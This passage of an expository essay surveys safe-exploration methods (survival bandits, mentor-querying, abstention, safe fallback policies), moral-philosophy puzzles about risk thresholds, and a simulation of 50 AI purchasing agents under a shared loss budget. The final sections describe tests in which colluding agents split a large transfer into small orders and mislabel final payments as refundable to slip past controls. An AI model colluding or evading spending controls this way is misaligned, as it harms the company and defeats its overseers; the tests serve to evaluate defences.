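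where Xₜ is the reward in round t. In bandits with knapsacks the resources usually only run down, but here the budget refills whenever the agent does well, so a good agent may never run out. The researchers' main example is a drug trial. The balance rises when a drug helps a patient and falls when it harms one, and an ethics committee chooses B before the trial starts.

Suppose the agent has a single action, which wins 1 with a probability of 0.6 and loses 1 otherwise. A budget of 10 then grows by 0.2 a round on average, yet ruin is still possible. Let q be the chance that the balance ever drops one unit below its present level. With a probability of 0.4 this happens at once. With a probability of 0.6 the balance first rises by one and then has to drop twice, which has a probability of q × q. So

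q = 0.4 + 0.6q²

which gives q = 2/3. (The other solution, q = 1, applies to games that don't favour the player.) Ruin from a budget of 10 takes ten such drops, so its probability is (2/3)^10, or about 1.7%. In general it is the chance of a loss divided by the chance of a win, raised to the power B. A budget of 5 gives 13%, and a budget of 20 gives 0.03%.

If every action can result in a loss, an agent with a budget of B losses can't avoid the risk of running out, because it may lose all of the first B rounds. With a budget of 3 and a 40% chance of losing each round, the chance of running out in the first three rounds alone is 6.4%.

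These figures hold only if no single loss is larger than 1. If each round also carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing a million, the chance of ruin within 1,000 rounds is at least 63%, whether the agent starts with 10 or 100,000. A starting budget protects against a run of small losses, but not against a single loss larger than the budget.

### Why a learner cannot match the best policy

In an ordinary bandit problem, a good algorithm's regret grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds, T. Riou and colleagues prove that no policy can guarantee even sublinear regret once ruin is possible. For any policy, there are some actions for which another policy earns more by an amount proportional to T.

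Suppose there are two actions. One wins 60% of the time and the other wins 40% of the time, but the agent doesn't know which is which. Its budget is 10. An agent that happens to play only the good action has a 1.7% chance of ruin. A careful agent might set aside 5 units for each action and stop playing an action once its share is gone. The bad action would always use up its share in the end, so the careful agent is ruined if the good action uses up its share too, which has a 13% chance of happening.

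A ruined agent loses every later reward, and the good action earns 0.2 per round. Over a million rounds, the careful agent therefore earns about 23,000 less on average than the lucky one, and over two million rounds about 46,000 less. Always playing the same action also fails, because an agent that picks the bad action is certain to be ruined.

Riou and colleagues look instead for a policy that no other policy beats in every case. Their policy first gives each action a separate share of the budget, as in the example. Once the balance has grown enough, the agent starts again with larger shares and explores more freely. Starting cautiously makes sense because the safest action may not earn the most. Suppose action S gains 1 unit in 10% of rounds, loses 1 unit in 1% and otherwise changes nothing, while action R gains 1 unit in 60% of rounds and loses 1 unit in 40%. R earns an average of 0.2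 per round and S only 0.09. But starting from a budget of 2, the chance of ruin is 44% with R and 1% with S. A good policy builds up a reserve with S and then switches to R.

Veroutis and Godin (2024), in *Survival Multiarmed Bandits with Bootstrapping Methods*, tested how much caution helps. Their simulated agents had eight actions, 500 rounds and a starting budget of 0.5, with gains and losses that made ruin a constant risk. The standard algorithm, UCB, favours actions it has tried less often, because they might be the best. The cautious agents used each action's past rewards to simulate 100 possible futures, and subtracted a penalty λ for every future that ended in ruin. The researchers ran each policy 1,000 times.

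| Policy | Runs that survived | Average final budget |
|---|---|---|
| Standard UCB | 19.5% | 0.81 |
| UCB that explores less when the budget is low | 20.4% | 0.79 |
| Cautious, λ = 0 | 34.6% | 1.49 |
| Cautious, λ = 10 | 69.7% | 1.72 |
| Cautious, λ = 100 | 73.6% | 1.84 |
| Cautious, λ = 1,000 | 74.6% | 1.74 |

Up to a penalty of 100, the more cautious agents also ended up richer, because a ruined agent stops earning. Even at λ = 0, an agent that accounted for those lost earnings did much better than UCB. But a quarter of the most cautious agents were still ruined.

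How cautious an agent should be depends on its remaining budget and the time left. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (2025) proves that an agent with a large enough budget should maximise its expected reward and ignore survival. The budget needed for this falls as the end approaches, because fewer rounds remain in which to lose. When the budget is small and many rounds remain, the agent should, under certain conditions on the rewards, prefer a safe action even if it raises the chance of survival only slightly, because all later rewards depend on survival.

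### A small average can still be fatal

A gambler can watch the balance fall and play more carefully, but an agent facing a catastrophe gets no such warning. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* illustrates this with the "Heaven or Hell" problem, in which one action leads to high rewards forever and the other to low rewards forever. An agent that can learn only by trying them can do no better than guess.

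The usual standard in learning theory, sublinear regret, only requires the average regret per round to shrink towards zero. Plaut and colleagues point out that this is too weak when a mistake can be fatal. An algorithm that makes 1,000 errors in a million rounds and 10,000 in 100 million meets the standard, because its error rate falls from 0.1% to 0.01%. But if each error has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, the agent has only about a one in 23,000 chance of surviving the first 1,000 errors.

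They therefore require the total regret to go to zero as T grows. This is possible because T is the planned length of the run, which the agent knows in advance. The chance that something has gone wrong can only rise during a run, but an agent that expects to act for a billion rounds can set stricter rules from the first round than one that expects to act for a million, and so end up with a lower total risk.

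The agent can also ask a mentor, such as a doctor supervising an AI surgeon. The mentor shows which action they would take in the current situation, and the agent takes it. Regret is the mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe over the whole run minus the agent's. The number of questions must grow more slowly than T, so that the agent gradually learns to act without help.

### When a mentor is not enough

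A mentor's answer about one situation is useful only if it applies to others. Plaut and colleagues assume what they call local generalisation. Let m(x) be the mentor's action in situation x, and μ(x, a) the chance of avoiding catastrophe when the agent takes action a there. For any two situations x and x′,

|μ(x, m(x)) − μ(x, m(x′))| ≤ L × distance(x, x′)

where L is a constant. In words, an action that the mentor chose in a similar situation is nearly as safe as the one the mentor would choose now. If L is 0.5 and the situations are 0.001 apart, copying the old answer adds at most 0.0005 to the risk.

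Even with this assumption, they prove that any agent whose number of questions grows more slowly than T can be almost certain to cause a catastrophe that the mentor would certainly have avoided. This holds even if the agent knows L and every situation it will meet in advance.

In the proof, the situations are points on a line from 0 to 1, divided into many short sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe and the other is slightly risky, and knowing the safe action in one section doesn't help the agent predict the safe action in the next. Suppose there are a million rounds and 10,000 sections, L is 1, and the agent asks 1,000 questions. It then asks nothing in at least 9,000 sections, so it can only guess there, and it guesses wrong about 450,000 times. Each wrong guess carries a risk of at most one in 20,000, and one in 40,000 on average, but together they add up to about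 11 expected catastrophes, which leaves a survival chance of roughly one in 77,000.

Local generalisation makes each mistake small here, but mistakes will be rare only if the mentor's behaviour follows some pattern that the agent can learn.

### Learning by asking

Plaut and colleagues therefore also require the mentor to follow a rule from a family that the agent knows and that is not too rich. "Operate if the tumour is wider than some number of millimetres" is a simple family, because a few answers narrow the number down. A common measure of richness is the VC dimension, the largest number of situations for which the family contains a rule for every possible pattern of answers. It is 1 for the tumour family, since no rule in it means operating on the smaller of two tumours but not the larger. For families like this one, the situations must also be partly random, so that nobody can choose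 each one to make the agent fail.

The algorithm has two parts:

- **Learning the rule.** The agent gives every rule in the family a weight and picks one at random in each round, favouring those with more weight. Now and then it asks the mentor, whether or not it is in doubt, and cuts the weight of every rule that would have given a different answer.
- **Checking for familiarity.** Before it acts on its chosen rule, the agent looks for a nearby situation in which the mentor took the same action. If there is none within a set distance, it asks.

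Learning the rule limits the number of mistakes, and the familiarity check limits how much risk each one adds. If one number can describe a situation, the number of mistakes over T rounds grows roughly with the cube root of T, while the most risk a single mistake can add shrinks in proportion to 1/T^(2/3). Over a million rounds, the agent makes about 100 mistakes that each add at most 1 in 10,000 to the risk, for a total of at most about 1%. Over a billion rounds, it makes about 1,000 mistakes, but each adds at most 1 in a million, so the total risk falls to at most about 0.1%.

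When a situation takes more numbers to describe, the guarantee weakens quickly:

| Numbers that describe a situation | Rounds | Share of rounds with a question | Added risk over the whole run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 million | 10% | 1% |
| 1 | 1 billion | 3% | 0.1% |
| 2 | 1 million | 25% | 6% |
| 2 | 1 billion | 13% | 1.6% |
| 10 | 1 million | 72% | 52% |
| 10 | 1 billion | 61% | 37% |

These figures use the growth rates in the theorem and leave out its constants and a logarithm that is about 14 at a million rounds. They show how the guarantee changes, not how well a real agent would do. A camera image takes thousands of numbers to describe, so the theorem guarantees very little for a robot that relies on a camera.

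### Earning rewards as well

An agent that only avoids catastrophe may achieve nothing else. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* extends the result to agents that also collect rewards and whose actions change the situations they meet later. Some of these situations may be impossible to escape.

Older definitions of regret can assign low regret to an agent that has fallen into a trap, because they compare it with a good policy in the situations that the agent itself reaches. Once the agent is in Hell, every action is equally bad, so it appears to perform perfectly. The 2025 extension instead starts the mentor and the agent from the same point and lets each act separately. If the mentor reaches Heaven and the agent reaches Hell, the agent's regret is nearly T.

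The main theorem bounds an agent's regret in rewards at T + 1 times its regret in a version of the catastrophe problem that adds up the risks, where T is the number of rounds. The bound holds because an agent that falls into a trap loses at most all the rewards of the run. For example, an added risk of 0.1% over a million rounds means an expected loss of about 1,000 units of reward. As long as the total risk goes to zero, the average loss of reward per round does too. A small average loss is good enough for ordinary rewards, so only the risk of a trap has to go to zero in total.

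The algorithm is far from practical. It has to work through a very large list of candidate rules, and when situations are complicated, the number of questions it asks and its regret both grow almost as fast as T.

### Doing nothing when in doubt

Mentors aren't always available. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2026) studies an agent that can abstain instead. Abstaining brings a reward of 0, while acting brings at most 1 but can do unlimited damage. The agent already has a policy that works in familiar conditions. The paper measures unfamiliarity as the distance from those conditions and assumes that rewards change only gradually with distance.

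Standard bandit algorithms begin by trying every action once. Liaw and Plaut prove that if very unfamiliar situations are common enough, this first try alone can have infinite expected regret. They also prove that caution can't always help. Suppose every situation is at a distance of 1,000 from what the agent knows, and the run lasts 1,000 rounds. In one world acting always earns 1, and in another it loses 999. An agent that tries once may lose 999, while one that never tries may miss out on 1,000, so no policy does well in both worlds.

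Between these extremes, the algorithm draws a trusted region around the familiar conditions and always abstains outside it. The region's radius is the natural logarithm of T, the number of rounds, which is about 14 for a million rounds. Inside the region, the agent acts in each of many small cells until the results show that acting there does harm, then abstains in that cell permanently. For any fixed mix of situations, the average regret per round goes to zero as T grows.

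This agent learns partly by doing damage, although the trusted region limits the damage each attempt can do. The model also has no truly irreversible harm. Liaw and Plaut acknowledge that a long enough run can make up for any loss. The model therefore suits a company with a long future better than a patient in surgery.

Doing nothing also has to be safe. A trading program can usually stop trading, but a surgeon can't walk away halfway through an operation.

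### Falling back on a safe policy

Many safe exploration methods keep an ordinary cost budget and give the agent a policy already known to be safe. Liaw and Plaut point out that these methods usually also require knowing the largest possible violation and how much of the budget the safe policy leaves unused.

Suppose the cap on expected cost is 10, the safe policy costs 6 and the worst experiment costs 100. The agent can then experiment with probability p as long as 6 × (1 − p) + 100 × p is at most 10, or about 4% of the time. If the worst experiment could cost a million, the agent could experiment only about four times in a million. If the cost of an experiment had no upper limit, the agent could not experiment at all.

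*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) uses the safe policy more flexibly. Its algorithm, SOOPER, learns over many episodes, each with a cap on expected total cost. Before each action, the agent adds the cost so far to a pessimistic estimate of the cost of taking that action and then following the safe policy for the rest of the episode. If the sum is below the cap, the agent takes the action. Otherwise it takes the safe policy's action. With a cap of 25 and an estimate of 12, the agent may take the action if the cost so far is 10, but not if it is 14.

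The agent does its riskier planning in a learned model of the world. When the safe policy would have to step in, the simulated episode ends and the agent gets a cautious estimate of the reward that policy would have earned from there. The agent therefore looks for routes that earn more than the safe policy without needing it to step in. It also gets a bonus for visiting situations where the model is uncertain, which makes the estimates more accurate and gradually allows more actions.

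Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, every episode meets the cap on expected cost and the average regret shrinks towards zero. They tested SOOPER on five simulated tasks in which the safe policy came from a slightly wrong simulator. It stayed within the cap on all five and earned at least as much reward as any other method that stayed within it. They also trained a remote-controlled race car to reach a goal behind three tyres. The car ended up earning about twice as much reward as the safe policy and stayed within its cost limit throughout five repetitions.

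The method relies on resets. After each episode, even one in which the car clips a tyre, the car returns to a starting position with a fresh budget. Wendl and colleagues list learning without resets as an open problem, along with guaranteeing that the agent will avoid particular states. Their cap also applies to expected cost, so a rare and severe harm could still occur under it, as earlier sections described.

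*SHAPO* (Mani, Pequignot and colleagues, 2026) starts without a safe policy, so its agent begins by acting at random. The method aims to reduce the total harm over all the policies the agent passes through in training, as well as the number of episodes with very high harm. At each update, the agent works out how to improve a slightly worse version of its current policy. In a simplified analysis, this gives more weight to unsafe actions that the agent rarely takes. On standard simulated tasks, the method lowered the total number of failures and often earned more reward. But failures still happen during training, so the method suits simulators and robots that can survive a crash.

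### What each method needs in advance

| Method | What the agent needs beforehand | Harm it accepts while learning |
|---|---|---|
| Survival bandit (Riou and colleagues) | A cap on each loss, and a starting budget well above it | A fixed chance of ruin |
| Asking for help (Plaut and colleagues) | A mentor, a way to tell how similar situations are, and a family of rules that includes the mentor's | The mentor's own risk, plus an extra that shrinks as runs get longer |
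| Abstaining (Liaw and Plaut) | A harmless way to do nothing, familiar conditions in which acting pays, and a limit on how fast rewards change | Limited losses inside the trusted region |
| Fallback with a known margin | A safe policy, the budget it leaves unused, and the largest possible violation | Any cost up to the cap |
| SOOPER (Wendl and colleagues) | A safe policy, a model with reliable error margins, and resets | Any expected cost up to the cap, in every episode |
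| SHAPO (Mani and colleagues) | No safe policy or mentor | Failures during training, though fewer of them |

None of these methods solves the Heaven or Hell problem without outside knowledge. An agent with no safe action and no source of advice has to learn by trial and error.

### A budget of questions

The algorithms that ask a mentor still have something like an aggregate budget, but it covers questions instead of catastrophes. Questions are fungible in most of the ways that harms often aren't. A question takes about the same amount of the mentor's time whenever it is asked, and a manager can count the questions daily. In the table above, the agent with the simplest situations asks about 100,000 questions in a million rounds, which would take one person close to a full working year at a minute each. If the mentor runs out of time, a company can hire another.

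However, the agent can't earn permission to take risks by acting safely. The familiarity check works as a per-event limit, so each action needs a similar example from the mentor, no matter how many safe actions came before it.

The two rules can conflict. If the mentor caps questions and the agent continues after reaching the cap, it has to guess, and small risks add up as they do in the impossibility proof. A cap is safe only if the agent then stops or abstains in unfamiliar situations. Questions also cluster at the start, when almost everything is unfamiliar. A mentor who could easily handle 100,000 questions over a year may be unable to handle 5,000 on the first day. A car that meets an unfamiliar obstacle at 100 km/h can't wait a minute for an answer.

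### When the mentor is wrong

The guarantees compare the agent with the mentor, so an agent can have zero regret and still cause a catastrophe. A mentor with a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe each round will more likely than not cause one within a million rounds. An agent that copies this mentor perfectly has zero regret and runs the same risk.

Plaut and colleagues accept this. They argue that anyone who uses AI where the stakes are high should provide a mentor who is almost always safe, and that if no such mentor exists, it may be better to avoid the application. This condition is sensible, but checking that a person meets it raises the problem of measuring tiny risks again.

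Copying also spreads a mentor's mistakes. A doctor who misjudges a rare condition harms their few patients who have it, but 1,000 AI systems that learned from that doctor will all misjudge it.

An agent that relies on a mentor for safety can still outperform that mentor in other respects. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* cites a 2019 result by Kosoy in which the agent eventually earns the best possible reward, even though the mentor only has to avoid unsafe actions and sometimes choose the best one. The result assumes a limited number of situations and of possible worlds, and a mentor who never makes a fatal mistake.

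### When a new situation looks familiar

The familiarity check can fail if the agent's distance measure treats situations that need different answers as similar. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* gives the example of two spots on an X-ray, 3 mm and 3.1 mm wide. Normally their cancer risk is about the same, but if the risk jumps for any spot over 3 mm, a system that compares widths will treat the spots as similar and copy the wrong answer. A better measure would place them far apart, but someone would have to know about the jump to build it.

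The agent only needs to know how far its current situation is from the nearest example, not everything that makes situations alike. But the theorem assumes that the agent always gets this distance right, and reliably detecting unfamiliar inputs remains a major unsolved problem. If an agent meets 10,000 unfamiliar situations and its detector misses one in 1,000, it will act without advice in about ten. If each of those has a one in ten chance of being deadly, the agent will probably not survive.

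Plaut and colleagues reply that some assumption of this kind is unavoidable. Without it, the agent would have to copy the mentor perfectly, and they prove that this is impossible in general, even when the mentor's rule comes from a simple family.

The assumption also has a practical advantage over a direct estimate of catastrophic risk, because people can safely test part of it. They can show a detector thousands of harmless but unusual images and count how many it mistakes for familiar ones. A miss does no harm, so they can repeat the test until the error rate is clear. But the test covers only the kinds of unusual image that somebody thought to include.

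## What happens when every single event stays within its limit?

An agent that checks each new situation separately can't use earlier caution to justify one large harm, but it can take many actions that each pass the check and together do harm that nobody would have approved. Philosophers found this problem in moral rules about risk, and computer scientists have since reproduced it with simulated purchasing agents.

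### A threshold for grave wrongs

Some moral theories forbid certain acts however much good they would do. Immanuel Kant held that people must always keep their promises, and Elizabeth Anscombe held that it is always wrong to knowingly punish an innocent person. Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, treats these as examples of a type of view in which one consideration outranks any amount of another. A rule that no gain can justify a catastrophe also belongs to this type.

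Such rules are easy to apply when the facts are certain. But a judge never knows for sure that a defendant is guilty, so the rules must also cover acts that might be wrong. Huemer considers three ways to extend them.

The strictest rule forbids any act that has any chance of being the grave wrong. That would rule out nearly everything, since almost any act might break a promise that the person has forgotten. The most lenient rule forbids only acts that are certain to be the grave wrong and weighs all others against their benefits. The ban would almost never apply, because almost nothing is certain. The remaining option sets a threshold t for the probability that an act is the grave wrong. The rule forbids acts above t, whatever their benefits, and allows acts below t if their benefits are large enough.

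The threshold is a per-event limit on risk, and it seems the only one of the three that people could live by. Jackson and Smith (2006), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, showed how it goes wrong. Two skiers are each about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people, a different ten in each case. Only a sniper can stop them, by shooting them dead. The sniper's moral theory requires killing deliberate attackers to save their victims, but absolutely forbids killing someone who endangers others by accident. The sniper can't tell whether the skiers know what they are doing. If each has an independent chance p of being innocent, the chance that at least one is innocent, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* gives it, is

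1 − (1 − p)² = 2p − p²

With a threshold of 10% and a p of 8%, the sniper may shoot either skier. But shooting both carries a 15.4% risk of killing an innocent person, so the rule forbids it.

This breaks Huemer's principle that if it is right to do A whether or not you do B, and right to do B whether or not you do A, then it is right to do both. The "whether or not" condition excludes cases where one act changes the effect of the other. For example, a bomb-disposal officer may be able to stop a bomb by cutting either the red wire or the blue one, but set it off by cutting both. The principle does cover the skiers, because shooting the first doesn't change the effect of shooting the second.

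### Adding up the risk of convicting the innocent

The obvious fix is to apply the threshold to the combined risk, which makes it a risk budget. Huemer tests this on the criminal courts. Suppose the threshold for the risk of punishing an innocent person is 10%, and courts convict only if the chance of innocence is below one in 10,000, a thousand times stricter than the threshold. If every conviction carried a one-in-10,000 chance of innocence, the chance that at least one convict was innocent would pass 10% after about 1,050 convictions, so almost any large country would have to close its courts.

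It is also unclear whose convictions should count. If convictions by every court count, the standard of proof has to rise with each trial until no evidence is good enough. If only a jury's own convictions count, two defendants with the same evidence against them can face different standards. Under a 5% limit, a new jury could convict at 95% certainty, but a jury that had already convicted someone with a 4% chance of innocence would need about 99%. Jurors with different histories might need different standards in the same trial.

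Lowering the per-event limit as the budget runs out makes sense for fraud losses. But a court that did the same with a yearly budget for wrongful convictions would acquit people in November whom it would have convicted in January on the same evidence.

### A separate limit for each person

Ron Aboodi, Adi Borer and David Enoch replied to Jackson and Smith in 2008 that the threshold should apply to each person separately. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains their view, the risk of wronging each particular person matters, not the risk of wronging somebody or other. Each skier has an 8% chance of being an innocent victim, so the sniper may shoot both. The 15.4% chance that at least one of them is innocent isn't a risk to anyone in particular. On this view, courts may also punish people, even though they are almost certain to punish some innocent people every year, because they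 can keep the risk to each person small.

The skier puzzle arises even when all the risks fall on one person. Lee-Stronach (2018), in *Morality Under Risk*, describes a patient with three life-threatening conditions. Each condition needs its own drug, and each drug might harm her. If each drug carries a 4% risk and the threshold is 10%, the doctor may give any one of them. All three together carry a risk of 11.5%, so the doctor may not give the full treatment.

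Huemer raises a worse problem. Joe is a soldier in a just war, and any of three tactics would end the war and save many times more people than it killed. He can shoot the enemy leader's brother, who may be an innocent civilian. He can bomb a building with 500 people in it, who are either all civilians or all combatants. Or he can have a computer randomly choose one of ten cities, each with a million innocent inhabitants, and destroy it with a nuclear missile.

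| Tactic | Highest risk to any one innocent person | Expected innocent deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Shoot the brother | 10.1% | 0.1 |
| Bomb the building | 10% | 50 |
| Destroy a random city | 10% | 1,000,000 |

A limit of 10% per person would forbid Joe to shoot the brother but allow him to launch the missile. A limit on each person's risk does not limit how many people can bear a risk just below it. Regulators who limit individual risk therefore usually consider the total as well, as HSE does for industry and as the rules for rocket launches require.

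### Where could a threshold come from?

Critics also ask why the threshold should be 10% and not 9% or 11%. In *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, Tarsney derives a figure from a principle called stochastic dominance. One option dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach each level of value and more likely to reach at least one. For example, a ticket that pays $2 if a coin lands tails dominates a ticket that pays $1 if it lands heads, even though the second pays more when the coin lands heads. Both have a 50% chance of paying at least $1, but only the first can pay $2.

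Suppose you have tickets for a big game, but you may have promised to help your friend Petunia paint her house today, and you can't reach her. Keeping a promise outranks every ordinary pleasure, and breaking one is worse than every ordinary loss, so Tarsney represents them as plus and minus infinity. If you made no promise, the game is worth 20 and painting is worth 5.

| Chance of a value of at least… | Paint, if a promise is 50% likely | Game, if a promise is 50% likely | Paint, if a promise is 49% likely | Game, if a promise is 49% likely |
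|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100% | 50% | 100% | 51% |
| 20 | 50% | 50% | 49% | 51% |
| Plus infinity | 50% | 0% | 49% | 0% |

At 50%, painting does at least as well in every row, so painting is required. At 49%, the game has the better chance of reaching 20, so dominance no longer determines the choice. If there is also a one-in-three chance that your team will lose and spoil the afternoon, the threshold drops to 40%.

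This justifies a threshold, but only a very weak one. Under a 50% limit, a judge could punish a defendant who has a 49% chance of being innocent. Tarsney accepts that other principles may demand more caution, and that dominance treats a white lie and a killing alike. Why a strict threshold should be 1% or 0.1% therefore remains an open question.

Tarsney proposes judging each choice in the two-skier case separately, so if each shot is permissible, the pair is too. He argues that this fits theories with absolute bans, because they don't trade one choice against another. For example, they forbid telling a lie now even if that is the only way to avoid telling five lies later.

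Even if the sniper can kill both skiers with one bullet, Tarsney counts two choices as long as the sniper could also have shot them one at a time. If the single bullet is the only way, the sniper has one choice, with a 15.4% risk, and the rule forbids it. So whether the sniper may fire that bullet depends on whether separate shots were possible, which Tarsney admits is extremely counterintuitive.

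He argues, step by step, that anyone with an absolute ban has to accept something this odd. Someone may run a 1% risk of killing an innocent person to save ten others. So a thousand people may each do this, with different people at risk each time, although the chance that at least one innocent person dies is 99.996%. If they may, then one person may do it a thousand times in her life. She may then also do it a thousand times at the same moment, with one button, and as a single choice. If she may do that, she may also do it when exactly ten innocent people are sure to die, and even when she knows their names. By the end, she may kill ten innocent people for certain to save 10,000, which the theory was supposed to forbid.

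Stopping the chain at the step from a thousand people to one person acting a thousand times would give everyone a lifetime "moral risk budget". Tarsney rejects this because one person would be allowed to take a risk that another was not, only because the other had used up more of her budget. He would stop the chain at the single choice instead.

### Leaving out the improbable

Lee-Stronach keeps the absolute priority but changes which possibilities the agent considers. In his example, an official deciding whether to raise a speed limit always puts public safety first and considers the pleasure of faster journeys only to break a tie.

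Taken literally, this priority forces the official to decide by tiny differences in expected safety. Suppose raising the limit has a one in 1,000 chance of making the public careless, which would lose 1,000 units of safety, so the expected loss is 1. Keeping the old limit has a 45% chance of losing 2 units, so the expected loss is 0.9. The official must then keep the old limit, no matter how many passengers would enjoy the new one.

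Lee-Stronach lets the official ignore any possibility that is much less likely than its most likely alternative, for instance at odds below 1 to 99. The official then leaves the 1 in 1,000 chance out of the calculation but keeps the 45% chance. The expected losses become 0 and 0.9, and the official raises the limit. To the charge that the cut-off is arbitrary, Lee-Stronach replies that the right cut-off is the one that gives the best results when the official follows it as a rule, given the stakes, the quality of the evidence and the time available.

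He attributes puzzles like the skiers' to an unclear description of the choice. The official might care about the risk to a particular group, such as children at weekends, or about the risk that somebody is harmed at some time. Once the official decides which risk matters, the rule gives one answer.

That removes the contradiction, but the official's conclusion now depends heavily on how the possibilities are described. Suppose there is a 3% chance that the public will be careless on exactly one day this week. As a single possibility, it has odds of about 3 to 97, so the official has to consider it. If it is split equally into seven possibilities, one for each day, each has a chance of less than half a percent, so the official ignores all seven and sees no danger. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, raises this kind of objection to rules that ignore small probabilities.

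Ignoring a small chance is also risky if the same chance keeps coming up. Lee-Stronach's method for choosing the cut-off can handle this, as long as whoever sets the cut-off counts all the decisions it will apply to.

A limit on risk has to depend on the alternatives, because sometimes every option is bad. Suppose a hospital bans Drug C because its risk is above the limit, and the only alternative for one patient is Drug D, which is certain to kill her. If the ban holds whatever the alternatives, the doctor has to withhold the one drug that could save her. Lee-Stronach proves that every rule that ignores the alternatives in this way must sometimes forbid the better option, unless it gives no answer at all or bans only acts that are certain to be wrong.

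### Giving each risk a weight

Huemer's solution is to give up absolute priority. If a grave wrong that is certain to happen has weight W against an act, a probability p of that wrong has weight p × W. Two separate 8% risks then weigh twice as much as one. The puzzle disappears because there is no threshold for the two risks to exceed together.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a compromise that keeps part of the ban on killing innocent people. Suppose the value of saving lives can approach 100 but never reach it, while killing an innocent person counts as −1,000. Then no number of lives saved can justify an action that is certain to kill an innocent person, but a large enough number can justify an action whose risk of doing so is below 10%.

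Lee-Stronach found that the puzzle returns here as the question of whether past actions count. In his example, a donor chooses between a charity that reliably cures headaches and one that has a 1% chance of saving a life. The total value of cured headaches has a ceiling, so each additional cure is worth less. The donor gives $1,000 to cure headaches and then receives another $1,000 to donate. If the headaches already cured count towards the ceiling, the second gift should go to the life-saving charity. If each gift starts from zero, it should go to headaches again.

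Giving each risk a weight allows different risks to be added into one shared total. Two computer scientists at the Max Planck Institute for Software Systems have tested this approach for financial losses.

### Fifty purchasing agents

Mohammadi and Bindschaedler (2026), in *The Irreversibility Budget*, simulated a company with 50 AI agents that each buy supplies for a different product line. An agent may spend up to $50,000 on an order, and a second rule limits how often it can order. The company tolerates a total exposure of $250,000 per trading day, where exposure is the part of an order's value that the company could not recover.

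Each run lasts 1,000 time steps. In most of them, each agent has a 0.05% chance per step of proposing an order. For 50 steps, an alert about rising prices gives every agent the same good reason to buy, and the chance rises to 5%. That makes about 24 proposals in ordinary trading and about 125 during the alert. A typical order is worth about $15,000, and the company can recover 75% of an order's value on average.

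The researchers compared two systems. One checked each order only against the agent's own limits. The other also charged each order to a shared $250,000 budget before it went out, and refused any order that would exceed the budget. The charge was 52% of the order's value, because the unrecovered loss stays below that share 95% of the time. A $15,000 order therefore used $7,800 of the budget, although the average loss on an order that size was $3,750.

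With local limits alone, the company exceeded its tolerance in all 300 runs, even though every order obeyed those limits. Its exposure averaged about $600,000, which was 2.4 times the tolerance. With the shared budget, the company stayed within its tolerance in every run. The researchers then changed the number of agents and kept the tolerance the same.

| Number of agents | Exposure with local limits only | Exposure with a shared budget |
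|---|---|---|
| 10 | Within the tolerance | About 0.48 times the tolerance |
| 50 | 2.4 times the tolerance | About 0.48 times |
| 200 | 9.7 times | About 0.48 times |
| 1,000 | 48 times | About 0.48 times |

The shared budget settles at about half the tolerance because the average loss is 25% of an order's value, about half of the 52% charge.

Local limits are almost certain to fail in this design, since 50 orders of $50,000 add up to $2.5 million. The company could guarantee the total with local limits by giving each agent a fiftieth of the tolerance, or $5,000 a day. But a typical order uses $7,800 of the budget, so most agents could not place even one. With 1,000 agents, each share would be only $250. As in the example with rewards of 700 and 400, local limits strict enough to guarantee the total also block useful actions that a shared budget can allow.

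### Why a breaker acts too late

A company might prefer to let the agents work and stop them all once losses reach $250,000. The researchers tested such a circuit breaker. When every loss was reported instantly, the final exposure was 1.03 times the tolerance. When reports arrived 50 steps late, the exposure was 2.2 times the tolerance, hardly better than with no breaker, because the alert was already over. A breaker can only respond to orders that the company can no longer fully undo.

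The shared account avoids this by reserving the charge before an order goes out. It then confirms the charge, or returns it if the order falls through. The system checks the agent's account, the account of its workflow (the group of agents working on the same task) and the company's account in a single step, so two agents can't both claim the last $10,000.

The shared budget also helps against fraud. In one test, colluding agents split a $1.5 million transfer into orders small enough to pass the local limits. The full amount got through under local limits, but only $459,000 got through under the shared budget, because the charge depends on the money at stake and not on the number of orders. Budgets that reset each period are weaker against fraud spread over time, and 72% of the fraud succeeded when it was spread over three periods.

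This protection also blocks useful work. The budget allowed all routine orders before the alert but only 14% of the orders that the alert prompted. Once the budget was used up, ordinary purchasing also stopped until the next period. A supervisor who could approve up to 50 extra orders restored 93% of the later orders, but this added $75,000 of exposure, which the system recorded separately. Doubling the budget also allowed more orders, but the company then exceeded its tolerance in up to a third of runs.

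One badly behaved workflow could also use so much of the shared budget that the others completed only 48% of their work. Limiting that workflow to 60% of the budget raised this to 89%. The shared budget therefore works better with smaller limits inside it.

### When the price is wrong

The shared account caps total charges, not total losses. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler deliberately broke the connection between the two in three ways.

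Mohammadi and Bindschaedler first set charges at half the correct level, and the company exceeded its tolerance in 32% of runs. Doubling the budget has about the same effect, for the same reason. Charges at four times the correct level let through only 5% of the value that agents proposed to spend. Managers will soon notice that most spending is blocked, but they may not notice low charges until the losses arrive. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler therefore recommend erring on the side of high charges.

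In another test, colluding agents could pass off final payments as refundable ones, which carry a lower charge, and the company exceeded its tolerance in 77% of runs. In the full design, the system labels each action instead of the agent, using evidence such as which tool the agent called. It charges anything it can't recognise at the highest matching rate. The design therefore relies on trusting the people who write and audit the classification, rather than the agents.

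The hardest problem was a shared cause. The researchers let the price alert also reduce the share of each order that the company could recover, from 75% to 25% on average. The account kept charging 52% of each order's value while the average loss was 75%. If the alert affects every order, an account that shows $250,000 means losses of about $360,000. The company exceeded its tolerance in 59% of runs, and the account did not show it. Raising the charges as soon as the alert began would have solved this, but raising them five steps late still left 39% of runs over its tolerance, and raising them ten steps late was no better than doing nothing.

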